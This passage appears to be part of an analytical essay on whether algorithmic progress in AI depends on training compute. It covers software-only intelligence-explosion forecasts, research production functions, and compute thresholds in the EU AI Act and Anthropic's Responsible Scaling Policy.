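The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues also apply it to algorithms through the product form A × T, which requires algorithmic progress to be scale-free. They therefore ask AI companies for efficiency estimates at several scales, so that researchers can separate the response to algorithms from the response to compute. They would also like figures for training compute since 2024. They still call this figure the best-measured part of their condition. That seems fair for the response to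 compute, but they infer the response to algorithms from it.

If half the measured growth in log efficiency depended on growing compute, the return to research at fixed compute would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 15% to 31% per ECI point.

### Five years without more compute

Suppose the compute-equivalent gain over an old recipe is

f = a(t) × Tˢ,

where a(t) is the part of progress that works at any scale, T is training compute relative to the starting year, and s measures how strongly the gain depends on compute. The product form assumes that s is zero.

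Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over an LSTM grew 2.1 times a year while compute grew 4.1 times a year. Growing compute alone accounts for a factor of 1.63, so s is about 0.35. Dividing 2.1 by 1.63 leaves a(t) growing only 1.29 times a year.

| | Product form (s = 0) | Scale-dependent gain (s = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain while compute grows 4.1 times a year | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
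| Yearly gain with compute fixed | 2.1 times | 1.29 times |
| Total gain after five years with compute fixed | 41 times | 3.6 times |
| The same gain in ECI points, at 6.5 per unit of natural log | 24 | 8 |

A forecaster who uses the product form would attribute three times as many ECI points to software as it could produce alone. The historical data do not reveal this error, because both versions imply the same 14 points a year while compute keeps growing.

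This is an illustration, not a forecast. The value of 0.35 comes mainly from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and later changes to the transformer seem to depend much less on scale. But even a small dependence, such as s = 0.1, would cut the five-year gain at fixed compute from 41 times to 20 times.

The example also shows why the two responses in the feedback loop can differ. Effective compute is f × T, or a(t) × T^1.35 when s is 0.35, so a 1% increase in training compute raises capability 1.35 times as much as a 1% improvement in a(t). If the response to compute is 6.5, the response to algorithms is 6.5 / 1.35, or about 4.8.

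Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme example in an appendix, where capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

With 100 units of compute, improving algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the simple product is wrong is credible in direction, but calling it conclusive is too strong because their experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters.

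Growing compute can also drive algorithmic progress through research, even if the product form is exactly right for training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiments are the main bottleneck and models algorithmic progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. With β equal to 1, chosen for illustration, and experimental compute fixed, A rises by the same amount every year. If it doubles in the first year, it is six times its starting value after five years, compared with 32 times if it kept doubling. This model rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, so it can't serve as evidence against one. It does show that the historical growth rate of A can mislead a forecaster even when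 better algorithms are perfectly compute-augmenting.

### Could researchers look for gains at fixed scale?

Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Past progress would then understate what researchers could achieve at fixed compute.

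Some evidence suggests that small-scale progress can be fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 per year. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so these gains don't require a frontier budget. But as with training costs, faster or better-used chips may account for some of the reduction.

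In a less encouraging experiment by the AI evaluation organization METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. This is the kind of fixed-scale problem an automated researcher would face. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% speedup estimated to cost about $2,500. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents may keep making progress for longer. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that more automated effort will keep producing gains at the same rate.

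Gundlach and colleagues point out that a compute limit could also lead researchers to miss algorithms that look unimpressive in small tests. This matters little for a forecast at fixed compute, since researchers couldn't have benefited much from those algorithms anyway, but it would delay progress once compute started growing again.

Directed research therefore makes a software-only acceleration more plausible than the historical split suggests, but it doesn't justify using the historical rate unchanged. That rate was measured while researchers had growing compute and algorithms suited to it.

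### What has to be true for data limits not to matter?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In such an explosion, AI improves its own software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forethought, a research organization, defines software progress as reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, so the explosion would not depend on a growing supply of data, and researchers could reuse the same data in each experiment.

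Forethought's argument requires algorithms to replace data as well as compute, since compute efficiency alone can't take a model below the loss floor set by its data. The efficiency factor for data therefore has to keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' conclusion that most past algorithmic progress came from rising data efficiency, which supports the argument. But Forethought says it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from limited data.

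Forethought also accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may really be progress in data quality. So far, developers have improved quality partly by filtering existing text and paying human experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, using reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

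New techniques create a second difficulty, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about transformers from a vast amount of human writing and code. No such material would exist for an architecture invented by AI, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough for models that need many examples to learn a concept.

Forethought replies that these handicaps stay about the same size from one step to the next. Suppose three successive steps of AI progress would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without a handicap. If every step takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the multiplier grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4, each step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. The conclusion therefore depends on a constant exchange rate between research effort and better data at levels of ability beyond anything yet measured. Forethought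 would be surprised if the data limits made the explosion more than twice as long, but this is a judgment about that unmeasured range.

Finally, the argument depends on algorithmic gains continuing without more training compute. Forethought admits that progress might be half as fast if training compute were constant. This would halve r, a measure of the returns to software research, from 1.5 to 0.75, for example, and r has to exceed one for progress to accelerate. Forethought says this slowdown could "very plausibly block" an explosion, but classifies it as a compute bottleneck instead of a data bottleneck.

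The classification is reasonable, and the article's claim about data can still hold under it. But a forecaster still can't ignore the problem, because if half of software progress depends on compute growth, r stays below one in this example even after every data bottleneck is removed.

### Compute for research is a different input

The debate about compute bottlenecks often mixes up two production functions. One turns training compute, data and a recipe into a model. The other turns researchers and experimental compute into better recipes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study the second. Their equation for the growth of algorithm quality A is

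dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where K is research compute, L is human and AI research labour, θ is a constant, φ measures how existing discoveries affect new ones, and λ allows for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. F is a CES function with elasticity of substitution σ.

If σ is below one, a fixed amount of research compute limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. Explosive growth then requires φ to exceed one, in which case existing human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is above one, explosive growth only requires φ + λ to exceed one, which they consider possible.

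One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. With compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

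The data can't settle the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant in the second estimate, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute.

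Whitfill and Wu's second version also makes the effective-compute assumption. They say that better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because such algorithms raise effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion. If gains depend on scale, small experiments benefit less than a frontier run does, so the two no longer rise by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, but they leave this out of their equation.

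Even a high σ in research would not justify the product form in training. Suppose AI researchers can discover excellent algorithms without the missing experiments, but those algorithms need ten times the training compute to be useful. They won't improve the next model if it is trained on the old budget. A software-only forecast therefore needs enough substitution in both the research and training production functions, with separate evidence for each.

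### Two kinds of compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble counts compute for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The total is an unweighted sum of the FLOP used in each, with no adjustment for better algorithms.

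A compute threshold treats models as equivalent when their capabilities may be very different. Suppose one developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on RL, while another spends 1.1 × 10²⁵ on pretraining alone. Only the second model crosses the threshold. Yet on some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning training improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On those benchmarks, the first model could match one pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

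A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater capability as training recipes improve. At the product-form rate of 2.1 times a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP using a 2024 recipe. The fixed-compute rate of 1.29 times a year would give 1.7 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold yearly gain would give 10²⁷. A regulator who wants the threshold to track a constant level of capability needs to know the rate of progress at the threshold's scale, which can differ from the rate at the frontier.

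The plain sum is still a sensible first filter. Without a reference recipe, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold on other grounds, and change the threshold as algorithms improve. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce them.

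Anthropic took the other approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments. The first version, from 2023, called for evaluations for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Either a fourfold increase in FLOP or a twofold increase combined with a training recipe twice as efficient could trigger an evaluation. The 2024 version kept the factor of four but added a separate trigger after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related methods, because Anthropic had no precise metric for those improvements.

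This kind of trigger avoids the fixed-compute error because the company measures a trained model instead of predicting its performance from its inputs. The result still depends on the reference recipe. If a new model cuts the reducible loss by 13%, a reference exponent of 0.093 makes this a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute, which triggers an evaluation, while an exponent of 0.154 makes it only a 2.5-fold increase, which does not. A dangerous skill can also improve much faster than general text prediction without the loss revealing it, so a trigger based on tests in the relevant domains is safer.

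The fourfold trigger belongs to those earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports.
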